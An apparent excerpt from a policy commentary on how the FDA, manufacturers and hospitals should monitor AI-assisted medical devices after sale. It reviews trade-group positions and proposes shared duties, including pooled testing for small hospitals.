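RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that AdvaMed, a trade association for manufacturers, argues the FDA should use existing quality systems rather than build new frameworks for AI after sale. MDMA, another manufacturers' association, points out that manufacturers must already monitor feedback and handle complaints. A second set of rules could indeed duplicate the first without making anyone safer, but a complaint system can't pick up faults that clinicians don't recognise.

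The American Hospital Association (AHA) wants more information from manufacturers. Manufacturers must already report adverse events, but the reporting tool's categories are malfunction, injury and death. The AHA suggests adding fields for how stable an algorithm is and for differences between its training data and the patients it is now used on. Hospitals can't easily make that comparison because the manufacturer has the training data. The AHA also wants the amount of monitoring to depend on the risk to patients, so that hospitals wouldn't have to audit a scheduling tool as closely as an insulin pump.

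The telehealth group ATA Action has taken a similar position on generative AI. It supports both manufacturer accountability and predetermined change control plans, according to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026). The two fit together well because a manufacturer that is accountable for a device needs a practical way to correct it.

Manufacturers and hospitals need to share responsibility. A manufacturer can't make staff respond to an alarm, and it won't know when a unit changes its protocol or moves its experienced nurses elsewhere. The hospital controls these things, so it should have to report relevant changes to the manufacturer and check that its staff use the system as intended.

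Small hospitals have the greatest difficulty with this division. If a small hospital had about nine episodes of instability a month, the rate of sepsis in the small rural hospitals at Mass General Brigham, it would need nearly four years to collect the 400 episodes in the intensive care example. It may also have nobody who can run the test. The manufacturer could pool data from similar hospitals and do the testing, as long as it reports the results by type of hospital.

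The small hospital would still have to supply its protocols, report changes and problems, and name someone on every shift who can switch the system off. It could agree these duties with the manufacturer in the purchase contract, along with how much notice it will get before an update. If the manufacturer won't support the local changes the hospital needs, the hospital should either use the system only for patients the authorised version suits or not buy it.
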